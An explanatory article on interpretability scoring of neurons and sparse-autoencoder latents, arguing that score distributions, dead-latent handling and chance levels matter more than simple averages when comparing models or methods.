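# Reporting full score distributions rather than averages in interpretability comparisons

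## How a neuron or learned feature gets an interpretability score

An interpretability score measures how well a person or a language model can understand one internal part of a neural network. Researchers compute these scores in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. They usually score a large sample of parts, average the results, and compare models or methods by the averages.

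Suppose the parts that method A finds have an average score of 0.7 and those that method B finds have an average of 0.6. A typical part from A may be somewhat easier to understand than a typical part from B, but the same averages could arise if every part from A were mediocre while B produced some excellent parts and many useless ones. In that case, a researcher could reasonably prefer B. The averages are also hard to interpret without knowing what a useless part would have scored, which differs a great deal between scoring methods.

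### What receives a score

A *unit* is whatever receives a score. The simplest unit is a neuron. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, the network computes a single number for the neuron, called its *activation*. The neuron fires on a token when its activation is above zero. A unit that responds to only one kind of thing is *monosemantic*, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

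Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units than neurons. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If $x$ is the list of neuron activations on a token, the SAE approximates it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly entry $i$ is active on that token. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total activation, so most of the $f_i(x)$ are zero on any given token. Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*, though many papers call it a feature. Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents, one of which fires on DNA sequences such as long strings of A, T, C and G. No single neuron in the layer did that job.

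A unit's *firing frequency*, or density, is the share of tokens on which it is active. Latents fire rarely, and in one of the SAEs from the same study a large group of them had frequencies around one token in 100,000. A *dead* unit never fires on the evaluation data, so the same latent can be dead on one body of text and alive on another. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE with 131,000 latents per layer and found that on average 15% never fired. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

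### Simulation: predicting activations from an explanation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known automatic score and applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4, a much larger model, first receives texts on which the neuron fires strongly, together with the activations, and writes a short explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003". A second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, then receives the explanation and some text without activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

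A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Predictions that rise and fall exactly in step with the true activations get 1, even if they are all too large or too small by the same factor. Predictions unrelated to the true activations get about 0, so 0 is the *chance level*. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 on this measure, while the vast majority scored poorly.

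The choice of test texts has a large effect on the score. A rarely firing neuron would be active on few tokens in random text, so the usual test mixes random texts with the ones that activate the neuron most. This makes the score easy to estimate but also lenient. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. But only five of the test's ten texts are random, and if one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about half a percent, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

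The same team took 300 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8 and tested those explanations on sentences written or chosen to expose errors. Of the phrases that fitted an explanation, 64% activated the neuron (the explanation's *precision*), and of the phrases that activated the neuron, 50% fitted the explanation (its *recall*). Within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores did not perform better on the new test. So even a score near the top of the scale is weaker evidence about a unit than it seems.

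Bricken and colleagues used a variant that compares the ranking of predicted and true activations instead of their sizes. They scored 540 token predictions per unit and drew half of the excerpts from across the unit's whole range of activation. When the simulator predicts the same value everywhere, most often zero, the correlation is undefined. The team recorded these cases as 0, so some of the zeros in their score distribution stand for missing values.

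### Detection and fuzzing: a yes-or-no test

Simulation is expensive because the large model has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed simpler tests that cost a fifth as much or less. In *detection*, a language model judge reads the explanation and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in each of a set of texts. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent fires on those tokens. An explanation that identifies the right word but omits the context required for the latent to fire can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

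The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, so the judge will accept texts where the latent doesn't fire. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow, so the judge will miss the cases with "won't". A test that includes both activating and non-activating texts can catch both errors.

The score is the share of correct answers, from 0 to 1. Its chance level depends on the mix of texts in the test set. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts for each latent, so a judge that guesses or always gives the same answer scores 0.5. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 texts per latent, four chosen because they activate it and ten chosen at random. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about ten times out of 14 and score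 roughly 0.71. One remedy is *balanced accuracy*, which computes the share of correct answers separately for activating and non-activating texts and averages the two, so that a judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

A very uneven test set can make the score meaningless. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. A small random sample of text will probably contain neither, in which case the correct answer is always "inactive" and an explanation that mentions only Socrates gets full marks. They propose a ranking test instead, in which the judge puts three texts in order, one each from the high, middle and low part of the latent's activation range. The score is the share of questions where the judge gets the whole order right. Guessing scores about 0.17, because three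 texts have six possible orders.

### Human ratings

People can also rate units directly. In Bricken and colleagues' study, one author rated units without knowing which were neurons and which were latents. He interpreted each unit, then rated his confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3), how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it (0 to 5), how well the unit's effect on the model's next-word predictions fitted it (0 to 3, with a possible extra point if the misfits were clearly weaker), and how specific it was (0 to 3). The maximum is 14, because a unit whose effects all fit cannot earn the extra point.

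The annotator rated separate slices of each unit's activation range, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who sees only their strongest examples. This kind of scale has no strict chance level. A score of 0 meant that the annotator could not form any hypothesis. The median neuron scored 0, while the median slice of a latent scored 12. Rating is laborious, which keeps samples small, and this one had 412 slices from 162 units.

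Researchers usually check automatic scores against human ratings, and the two agree moderately. Across 81 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Intruder tests

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all depend on a written explanation, so a low score may mean that the unit is hard to understand or that the model explained it poorly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove the explanation. The judge sees five short texts, four that activate the latent to a similar degree and one intruder that does not, and has to pick the intruder. The latent's score is the share of correct picks over many such questions, so guessing gives 0.2.

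The authors averaged 0.65 when they took the test themselves on 56 latents. A third of the latents scored above 0.8 and one in seven below 0.3, a spread the average does not show. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents much as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A small model, Llama 3.1 8b, averaged only 0.27, barely above guessing. Even without a written explanation, the score still depends on the judge's ability.

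### What a score of 0.5 means

The same number can stand for failure on one scale and respectable success on another.

| Test | Range | Score without any understanding | Meaning of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −1 to 1 | 0 | Partial success |
| Detection or fuzzing, even test set | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Failure |
| Detection, test set of Karvonen and colleagues | 0 to 1 | About 0.71 by always answering "inactive" | Worse than a constant answer |
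| Intruder test | 0 to 1 | 0.2 | Partial success |
| Three-way ranking | 0 to 1 | About 0.17 | Partial success |
| Human rubric of Bricken and colleagues | 0 to 14 | None defined | Close to no interpretation |

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tabulates the measures used in earlier studies, which include recall, precision, accuracy and several kinds of correlation. Scores from different tests are therefore not directly comparable, and even on a single test the raw numbers can mislead. Bricken and colleagues ran a yes-or-no test, with a chance level of 50%, on whether an explanation predicts which next words a unit promotes. Latents averaged 74% and neurons 58%, so latents scored three times as far above chance as neurons did (24 points against 8).

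Zhang and Wang give a general formula for this subtraction, which is the expected score with the explanation minus the expected score of an uninformative baseline. Researchers can measure the baseline by giving the judge another unit's explanation, as EleutherAI did. This is safer than assuming a chance level, because the judge may be biased towards one answer.

### From many scores to one number

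None of these procedures says anything yet about a model or a method. That takes one more step, which papers tend to pass over quickly: score a sample of units and average. Karvonen and colleagues score 1,000 latents that are not dead for each of more than 200 SAEs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) builds on their procedure and is unusual in writing the step out:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{\ell} \text{Score}(\ell)$$

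The SAE's interpretability score, $\mu$, is the mean score of 100 latents drawn at random from the 1,000 that have scores. *ScopeSAE* (2026) also reports a mean over 100 latents, but takes them from a pool already filtered for activation strength and number of contexts. Zhang and Wang point out that most SAE evaluations weight every latent equally in the average by default.

A small invented example shows what the average keeps and what it discards. Suppose methods A and B each yield ten units, with these scores on a detection test whose chance level is 0.5:

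| Method | Unit scores, in order |
|---|---|
| A | 0.65, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75, 0.75 |
| B | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 |

The *mean*, the sum of the scores divided by the number of units, is 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, as in the comparison at the start. It describes A's units well but none of B's, because no unit in B scores between 0.50 and 0.85. The *median*, the middle score when the scores are listed in order, is 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B. B's median correctly shows that its typical unit is useless, but it would be the same if B's three best units were useless too.

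A *quantile* generalises the median to other points in the list. The 0.8 quantile is the score that 80% of the units do not exceed. It is 0.70 for A and 0.85 for B, which reverses the earlier order. B is the better choice for someone who needs a few reliable units, say to monitor a model for one particular concept, while A is better for someone who wants at least a rough description of every unit.

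A *histogram* shows this clearly. It divides the scale into intervals and draws a bar for the number of units in each. A has one cluster around 0.70, while B has a large cluster near 0.5 and a small one near 0.9. The *cumulative distribution curve* gives the same information without intervals by showing, for each score, the share of units at or below it. At 0.6, the curve for A is still at 0, while B's has reached 0.7. At 0.8, A's is at 1 and B's is still at 0.7. Because the curves cross, the ranking of the two methods depends on the score a unit needs to count as understood.

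B's scores form a *mixture distribution*, meaning they combine two groups in fixed shares. Seven units have a mean of about 0.48 and three have a mean of about 0.88, so the overall mean is 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.60. The mean of a mixture can change because the units change or because the shares change. If B had five units of each kind, its mean would rise to 0.68, although neither kind would be easier to understand.

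## Dead units and the pile of scores at zero

Unlike in the last example, one group of units often has no scores, because a unit that never fires gives a judge nothing to explain or predict. Researchers can leave these units out of the average or give them a fixed score, usually zero, and this choice alone can determine which of two methods has the higher average. The choice is easy to overlook because a zero in a results file looks the same whatever produced it.

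### Where the zeros come from

A unit can score zero because it is dead, because it fires too rarely for the evaluation text to contain enough examples for a test, or because the scoring procedure fails even though the unit fires often enough. Some zeros are real results, since a useless explanation scores about zero on a correlation scale.

Bricken and colleagues had to deal with all of these. Of the 4,096 latents in their main SAE, 168 fired on none of 100 million examples. Another 292 fired on less than one example in a million and had other unusual properties. The team excluded both groups from further analysis, which left 3,636 latents, or 89% of the dictionary. In the automatic scoring, they also dropped a negligible number of units with fewer than 20 examples. Some live units had constant predictions, which made their correlations undefined. The team recorded these correlations as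 0, which caused an uptick at zero in their plot.

The pile of scores at zero therefore contains no dead latents. It mixes failed calculations with explanations that predicted nothing. A better explanation might raise the score of a unit in either group, but it can't help with a dead latent.

The exclusions don't change the study's main result. If the 460 excluded latents had all scored at chance on the next-word test, the latents' average would have fallen from 74% to 71%, still far above the neurons' 58%. Even if all 460 had scored zero, it would have been 66%. Readers can make this check whenever a paper reports how many units it left out.

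Scoring failures can also be more common in one group than in another. Claude, the language model that wrote the explanations, sometimes failed to separate its answer from its reasoning, so the simulator received the full reasoning instead. This happened for 19% of neurons and 13% of latents. The team found no significant effect on the scores, but if they had entered a zero for each failure, the neurons' average would have fallen more than the latents'.

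### How much text it takes to call a latent dead

Suppose a latent fires on a share $f$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it stays silent on all of $n$ tokens is

$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-fn}$$

A latent that fires on one token in a million has a 37% chance of looking dead on a million tokens. The chance is 14% on two million tokens, which Karvonen and colleagues use for their automatic scoring, and below 0.01% on ten million. Real firings tend to cluster in particular documents, so the actual chances are higher.

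*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a latent as dead if its largest activation stays below a tiny threshold for 10,000 training steps (ten to fifty million tokens). It also logs the share of latents that stay silent within a single batch, but treats this figure as noisy because rare, meaningful latents often look dead in one batch. A third measure, the recovery rate, is the share of latents silent in one window that fire in the next. A high rate means that many of the "dead" latents were only temporarily silent, or that training has revived them.

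Death rates vary widely even with long windows. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of latents are dead in standard SAEs with about 4,000 latents, and that a training method brings this close to zero. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* cites an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive, and another with 16 million, of which 7% were dead.

Part of the variation comes from the network under study. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that 50% to 95% of latents go unused on many networks, especially in biology and vision. In these networks, a few dimensions of the activations take large values on every input. Each latent computes a weighted sum of the activations, so these dimensions add nearly the same amount to the sum every time. In a ReLU SAE, the standard type, a latent fires only when its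 sum is above zero. If the amount added is negative enough, no input can raise the sum above zero, and the latent is dead before training starts.

The study measures the strength of this effect by

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\|\mu\|$ is the size of the mean activation and $\|\sigma\|$ is the size of the variation around it. For a ReLU SAE with random starting weights, the predicted share of dead latents is $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution and $C$ is a positive constant. The share rises towards one half as $\gamma$ grows, because a random latent is as likely to have a negative constant part as a positive one. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest sums on each token, so there a latent can die with a positive sum if others are always larger.

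This matters when comparing models as well as methods. The same SAE recipe can leave few latents dead on one network and most of them dead on another, so an average over live latents covers very different shares of the two dictionaries.

### Latents that fire too rarely to score

Rare latents are harder to classify than dead ones because some rare latents are useful. Bricken and colleagues plotted the firing frequencies for each of their SAEs and often saw two peaks. In one SAE, the peaks were near one token in 100,000 and one in ten million. They reported informally that almost all latents in the more frequent group were interpretable and almost none were in the rarer group, which they call the ultralow density cluster. More of this cluster died with longer training, so they consider some of its latents effectively dead.

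In SAEs with many latents and a strong penalty on activation, the two groups overlapped in frequency, so a cut-off on frequency alone would have thrown out some meaningful rare latents or kept some useless ones. The team could still separate the groups by also measuring each latent's bias (a constant in its weighted sum) and how well the direction it detects matches the direction it writes.

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the work on a different one-layer model and reported the results in a comment on the paper. He found no dead latents, but about 60% of the dictionary fell into an ultra-low-frequency cluster of latents that each fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. That cut-off is a hundred times higher than the one Bricken and colleagues used, so the 60% isn't directly comparable with their 7%. However, Nanda's histogram had two clear peaks, with the cut-off between them.

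The latents in the cluster were near-duplicates. They detected almost the same direction, and 95% of them fired together on one input. A second SAE, trained with a different random seed, produced a cluster with the same direction. Nanda tried to interpret this direction but could not. Removing the cluster lowered the SAE's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

Including these latents can greatly change the average score. Suppose the other 40% of latents had a mean score of 0.70 and the cluster scored zero. The average would be 0.70 without the cluster and 0.28 with it. A random sample of 100 latents would also contain about 60 near-copies of one another, so it would provide much less independent information than 100 distinct latents.

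Some studies avoid the problem by requiring a minimum number of examples. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which tests SAEs on medical text, scores only latents with at least 250 examples in 49 million tokens. With contexts of 256 tokens, a latent must be active in about one in 770 contexts to qualify. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples 150 latents from a model of protein structure and scores the 141 that pass a density screen. Such rules give the judge enough material, but they exclude latents that are too rare to test, so the reported average no longer covers the rare concepts that a large dictionary might be meant to find.

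### Averages over live units and over all units

If dead units count as zero, the two averages have a simple relation:

$$\text{all-unit mean} = \text{share alive} \times \text{live-only mean}$$

More generally, if a share $p$ of units are alive with mean score $m$, and each dead unit is scored as $c$, the all-unit mean is $pm + (1-p)c$. An invented comparison between two SAEs shows how much the result depends on $c$.

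| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dead latents | 400 | 50 |
| Live-only mean | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| All-unit mean, dead latents at 0 | 0.48 | 0.665 |
| All-unit mean, dead latents at 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

SAE A scores clearly higher than B on live latents alone, but clearly lower when dead latents count as zero. On a yes-or-no test with a chance level of 0.5, one could argue that a dead latent should get 0.5, since it is no worse than a useless live one. The two SAEs then nearly tie. A moves ahead once $c$, the score given to dead latents, exceeds about 0.53.

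A dead latent could arguably even get a score of 1, because "This latent never fires" is a perfectly accurate explanation of it, and a judge who believed that explanation would give the right answer on every text. With $c = 1$, A would win by 0.88 to 0.715. No experiment can settle which value of $c$ is right, because $c$ expresses how much the researcher minds having a dead latent. A paper that reports $p$ and $m$ separately lets readers choose their own $c$.

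In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) averaged scores over all latents. They trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so they could check each latent against the feature it most resembled. They scored each latent by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. A latent that never fires never detects its feature, so its F1 is zero.

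The best results came from Matryoshka SAEs, in which each nested group of latents has to reconstruct the activations on its own. Their average F1 peaked at about 0.88 but dropped when only a few latents could be active at once. The authors attribute the drop to dead latents rather than to the design. Some experimental evidence supports this, since a modified training loss left fewer latents dead and produced better SAEs, most clearly in the range where the drop occurred. They add that these latents weren't entirely dead, since they still fired occasionally. If the average had covered only live latents, it might have shown little or no drop, and readers would not have learned about the training problem.

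### Selection by survival

A subtler flaw of the live-only mean is that mediocre latents lower it if they stay alive but not if they die. Suppose that B's worst 350 live latents average 0.5. They contribute 175 to the total score of 665 for B's 950 live latents, so the other 600 average 490/600, or 0.817. That is higher than the average for A's 600 live latents, although B's live-only mean is 0.10 lower than A's. B's mean is lower because it includes the 350 mediocre latents, while A may have lost latents of the same kind.

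Medical statisticians call this problem *truncation by death*. A trial might compare patients' quality of life a year after two treatments. Patients who have died have no quality of life to measure, unlike patients who missed an appointment, whose quality of life just wasn't recorded. If one treatment saves frail patients who would have died under the other, their poor health lowers the average among its survivors, and the better treatment can look worse.

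Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin's *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (2002) gives a general framework for such cases. Patients are grouped by what would happen to them under each treatment, and outcomes are compared only among those who would survive under both. Nobody can observe one patient under both treatments, so membership of this group is uncertain. Junni Zhang and Rubin (2003) derived upper and lower bounds on the effect in this group when death truncates the outcome.

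The method does not transfer directly to SAEs, because a patient is the same person under either treatment, whereas latent 12 in A has no inherent counterpart in B. Researchers could try matching each latent in A to a similar one in B. Bricken and colleagues did something similar for another purpose. For each latent in one SAE, they found the latent with the most similar activations in an SAE from a second model, and the median correlation of the pairs was 0.72. Comparing only well-matched pairs would show which SAE represents shared concepts more clearly, but it would leave out every concept that appears in only one SAE.

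Trimming is cruder but needs no matching. The researcher removes the lowest scores from the SAE with more live latents until both SAEs have the same number, then compares the means. In the example, this raises B's mean from 0.70 to 0.817, against 0.80 for A. This is the comparison most favourable to B, because it assumes that all of A's extra dead latents would have scored badly. If A's latents died at random, the fair comparison is the original one, 0.80 for A against 0.70 for B. The researcher cannot tell from the live scores which assumption is closer to the truth, so in this example those scores aren't enough to determine which SAE has the clearer latents.

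### Statistical models for a pile of zeros

Economists and engineers have long worked with data that contain more zeros than any ordinary distribution can fit. Two families of models for such data treat the zeros differently.

A *hurdle model*, which John Mullahy developed for counts in 1986, has one part for whether the outcome is zero and another for its size when it is positive, so all zeros come from the first part. In a *zero-inflated model*, zeros can come from two sources. Diane Lambert introduced the best-known version in *Zero-Inflated Poisson Regression* (1992) to describe manufacturing defects. A process in perfect order always produces zero defects, and an imperfect one produces a random number, which can also be zero.

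Firing counts fit Lambert's picture well. Let $\pi$ be the share of latents that are truly dead, and suppose the rest all fire with frequency $f$. The expected share of latents with no firings in $n$ tokens is

$$\pi + (1-\pi)e^{-fn}$$

If 100 of 1,000 latents are truly dead and the other 900 each fire on one token in a million, a test on a million tokens will find about 431 silent latents, the 100 dead ones and 331 that happened not to fire. On ten million tokens, the count falls to almost exactly 100. Real latents vary widely in how often they fire, so a serious model would need a distribution of firing frequencies, but the example shows why a count of "dead" latents should be reported with the number of tokens tested.

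Interpretability scores are usually not counts. For outcomes between 0 and 1, statisticians often use the flexible beta distribution, which gives no probability to exactly 0 or exactly 1. Raydonal Ospina and Silvia Ferrari extended it by giving these endpoints their own probability. In the version for zeros, a score is exactly 0 with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows a beta distribution with mean $\mu$. The overall mean again has the two-part form $(1-\alpha)\mu$. A regression can then estimate separately how SAE type, SAE size or firing frequency affects $\alpha$ and $\mu$.

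| Model | Where exact zeros come from | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdle | A single process that separates zeros from positive values | Dead latents at zero, all live scores above zero |
| Zero-inflated count | A group that is always zero, plus chance zeros from the rest | Firing counts for dead and rare latents |
| Zero-inflated beta | Only the separate probability at zero | Scores between 0 and 1, with dead latents at zero |

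Despite its name, the zero-inflated beta model works like a hurdle model, because its continuous part never yields an exact zero. But guessing can yield exact zeros when a score is the share of correct answers on a short test. A judge who guesses on an intruder test is wrong 80% of the time, so with five questions, about a third of useless latents will score exactly 0. The study of Boltz-1 gave each latent at least 24 trials, which reduces this chance to about 0.5%, so a large pile at zero there would suggest missing scores rather than unlucky guessing.

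Simulation scores need more care because they are correlations, which can be negative, so the artificial zeros fall mid-range among real scores near zero. None of these models can distinguish a dead latent from a failed calculation if both are stored as 0. Researchers can only preserve the difference by recording the reason for each zero when they score the unit.

### When dead latents changed a benchmark result

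Dead latents can distort a comparison even when no zeros enter an average. An example comes from the *feature absorption* measure in *SAEBench*, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues.

Absorption can happen when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE might have one latent for words that start with S and another for "short". Both should fire on "short". But training favours having few latents active, so the SAE can encode "starts with S" in the "short" latent and leave the general latent off for that word. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows a case in which the main latent for S looks easy to interpret but has an arbitrary gap, firing on every S-word in a prompt except "short". When the researchers removed latents one at a time on that word, a different latent had by far the largest effect.

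To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues first train a probe, a simple classifier that recognises a word's first letter from the model's activations. The probe supplies a direction $p$ that stands for the letter. For a word where absorption occurs, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. The lower sum covers the absorbing latents and the main latents for the letter, so the score is the share of the letter information that the absorbing latents carry. Other words get 0, and the final figure is an average over words.

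In the first release, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other types. The team then trained a new set with an improved recipe, and in the March 2025 results ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. After some inspection, the team came to believe that a high percentage of dead latents had caused the earlier result.

Their explanation is plausible. Absorption requires specific latents such as the one for "short", and an SAE with few live latents has less room for them. The benchmark's other results support this, since absorption got worse with dictionary size for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A large dictionary with many dead latents may have behaved like a small one. But the benchmark did not vary the number of dead latents while holding everything else fixed, and the new recipe may have affected absorption in other ways. The scoring rule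 also changed. The earlier version looked for a single absorbing latent above a set threshold, while the later one allows absorption to be spread across many latents. The reversal is good evidence that the first ranking was unreliable, but weaker evidence that dead latents were the only reason.

Leaving dead latents out of the average would not have helped here, because absorption is averaged over words rather than latents. The number of dead latents affected what the live ones did.

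### An encoder with twice as many dead latents

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) bears more directly on survival. It compares three dictionaries of 16,896 latents, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The first was an ordinary SAE, which uses a simple encoder to compute the activations of the latents. The second replaced that encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a hidden layer. The third used sparse coding, which has no trained encoder and instead searches for good activations separately for each input.

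The comparison used 500 randomly chosen latents per method. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent from the ten tokens that activated it most strongly, and a second copy of the model used that explanation to judge at least five new activating texts and five others.

| Method | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 11% | About 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | None | About 0.6 |

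The MLP encoder has the best scores and the most dead latents, a pattern that survivorship bias would produce. The sparse-coding figure provides little evidence on this point, because that method's activations are almost never exactly zero, so its latents can hardly count as dead.

A random draw from the full dictionary would include about 110 dead latents for the MLP and 55 for the SAE. But the procedure needs activating texts to write an explanation and more to test it, and a dead latent has none. The paper does not explain how dead latents were handled. Most likely, only live latents were sampled or the dead ones were dropped, in which case the medians cover only live latents.

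Entering zeros for the dead latents would then lower both medians. For the MLP, the dead latents would fill the bottom 22% of the list, so the overall median would be the 36th percentile of the live scores. For the SAE, it would be the 44th. The authors describe the MLP's scores as tightly clustered, so the MLP would probably still lead, but the medians alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Trimming gives a firmer answer about whether selection explains the MLP's advantage. Removing the worst 12% of the SAE's live latents would match the MLP's number of survivors, and the median of the remaining latents would be the 56th percentile of the SAE's live scores. Selection could explain the full gap only if the SAE's scores jumped from about 0.6 at the 50th percentile to 0.83 at the 56th, which is unlikely unless the scores form two well-separated groups. So the MLP's higher death rate probably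 doesn't fully explain its advantage.

The paper reports a Kruskal–Wallis significance test, which compares groups by the ranks of their scores, with a statistic of $H = 1856.33$. With 1,500 scores, $H$ cannot exceed 1,499, so the test cannot have used one score per latent. The medians may still be correct, but the reported $p$-value does not support them.

### Whether to leave dead units out

The argument for excluding dead latents is that they do no harm in use. A latent with zero activation adds nothing to the SAE's reconstruction. A researcher who looks up the active latents on a sentence will never see a dead one, so the live-only mean better reflects what that researcher will find.

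Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe dead latents as wasted capacity and a sign of training problems, which is an argument against ignoring them. Comparisons between SAEs usually hold the dictionary size fixed, but the nominal size means little if most of the latents are dead. The 34-million-latent SAE with 12 million live latents is, for practical purposes, a 12-million-latent SAE. Since Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability scores generally rise with dictionary size, a fair comparison should match the number of live latents or at least report it.

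Excluding dead latents also makes some improvements look like failures. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents during training to make them respond to inputs the SAE reconstructed badly, and this increased the number of latents that were probably interpretable. Suppose a similar step revived 200 of A's 400 dead latents in the earlier example, and the revived latents had a mean score of 0.70 while the others stayed the same. A would gain 200 useful latents, but its live-only mean would fall from 0.80 to 0.775.

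## Polysemantic units and distributions with two peaks

A unit that fires often can still score badly if it responds to several things and its explanation covers only one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that these things may be related in ways people don't recognize. A network may use a coherent concept that people have no word for, and a neuron for that concept would also look polysemantic and get a low score.

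The usual explanation for polysemanticity is *superposition*, in which the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. But Bricken and colleagues show that giving a neuron extra meanings can lower the loss even without superposition. They imagine a model with one on-off neuron and a text with four equally common features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires on one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

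### How extra meanings lower a score

Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on $k$ equally common concepts, and the explanation names one of them. Half of the test texts activate the neuron and half don't. A judge who applies the explanation perfectly will be right about all the inactive texts but only $1/k$ of the active ones, so the accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2k}$$

For the correlation, write 1 for firing and 0 for not firing. The neuron fires on half of the texts, and the judge predicts firing on a share $1/(2k)$, always correctly. The covariance is therefore $1/(2k) - 1/(4k) = 1/(4k)$. The variances are $1/4$ for the neuron and $(2k-1)/(4k^2)$ for the predictions. Dividing the covariance by the square root of their product gives

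$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2k-1}}$$

The table adds the accuracy on a test like that of Karvonen and colleagues, with four active texts out of 14.

| Meanings ($k$) | Accuracy, even test | Accuracy, 4 of 14 active | Correlation, even test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

The same neurons' scores are therefore distributed differently on the two scales. A neuron with four meanings scores 25% of the way from chance to perfect on the even detection test, but 38% of the way on the correlation scale. Scores for polysemantic neurons bunch up near chance on the detection test and spread out more on the correlation scale.

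Switching between accuracy and correlation can reverse which of two models has the higher average. Suppose every neuron in model A has two meanings. In model B, 55% of neurons have one meaning and the other 45% have worthless explanations. The average accuracy is 0.75 for A and 0.775 for B, but the average correlation is 0.58 for A and 0.55 for B. A histogram on either scale would have one bar for A and two for B, which describes the difference better than either pair of averages.

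The meanings of a real neuron are rarely equally common. If the named concept accounts for a share $s$ of the active test texts, the accuracy is $1/2 + s/2$. A neuron with five meanings can therefore reach 0.90 if the named one accounts for 80% of the active texts. A polysemantic neuron can also look monosemantic in its strongest examples, because $s$ is 1 if these all come from one concept.

A middling detection score could come from a precise but incomplete explanation or from a complete but very loose one. An explanation that covers every meaning but also wrongly matches a share $b$ of the inactive texts has an accuracy of $1 - b/2$. For a neuron with four meanings, this is higher than the accuracy of a precise explanation of one meaning when $b$ is below 75%.

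### How many meanings a neuron has

Estimates of $k$ are rough. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in the smaller Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.60 for a neuron with five equally common meanings and 0.75 for one with two.

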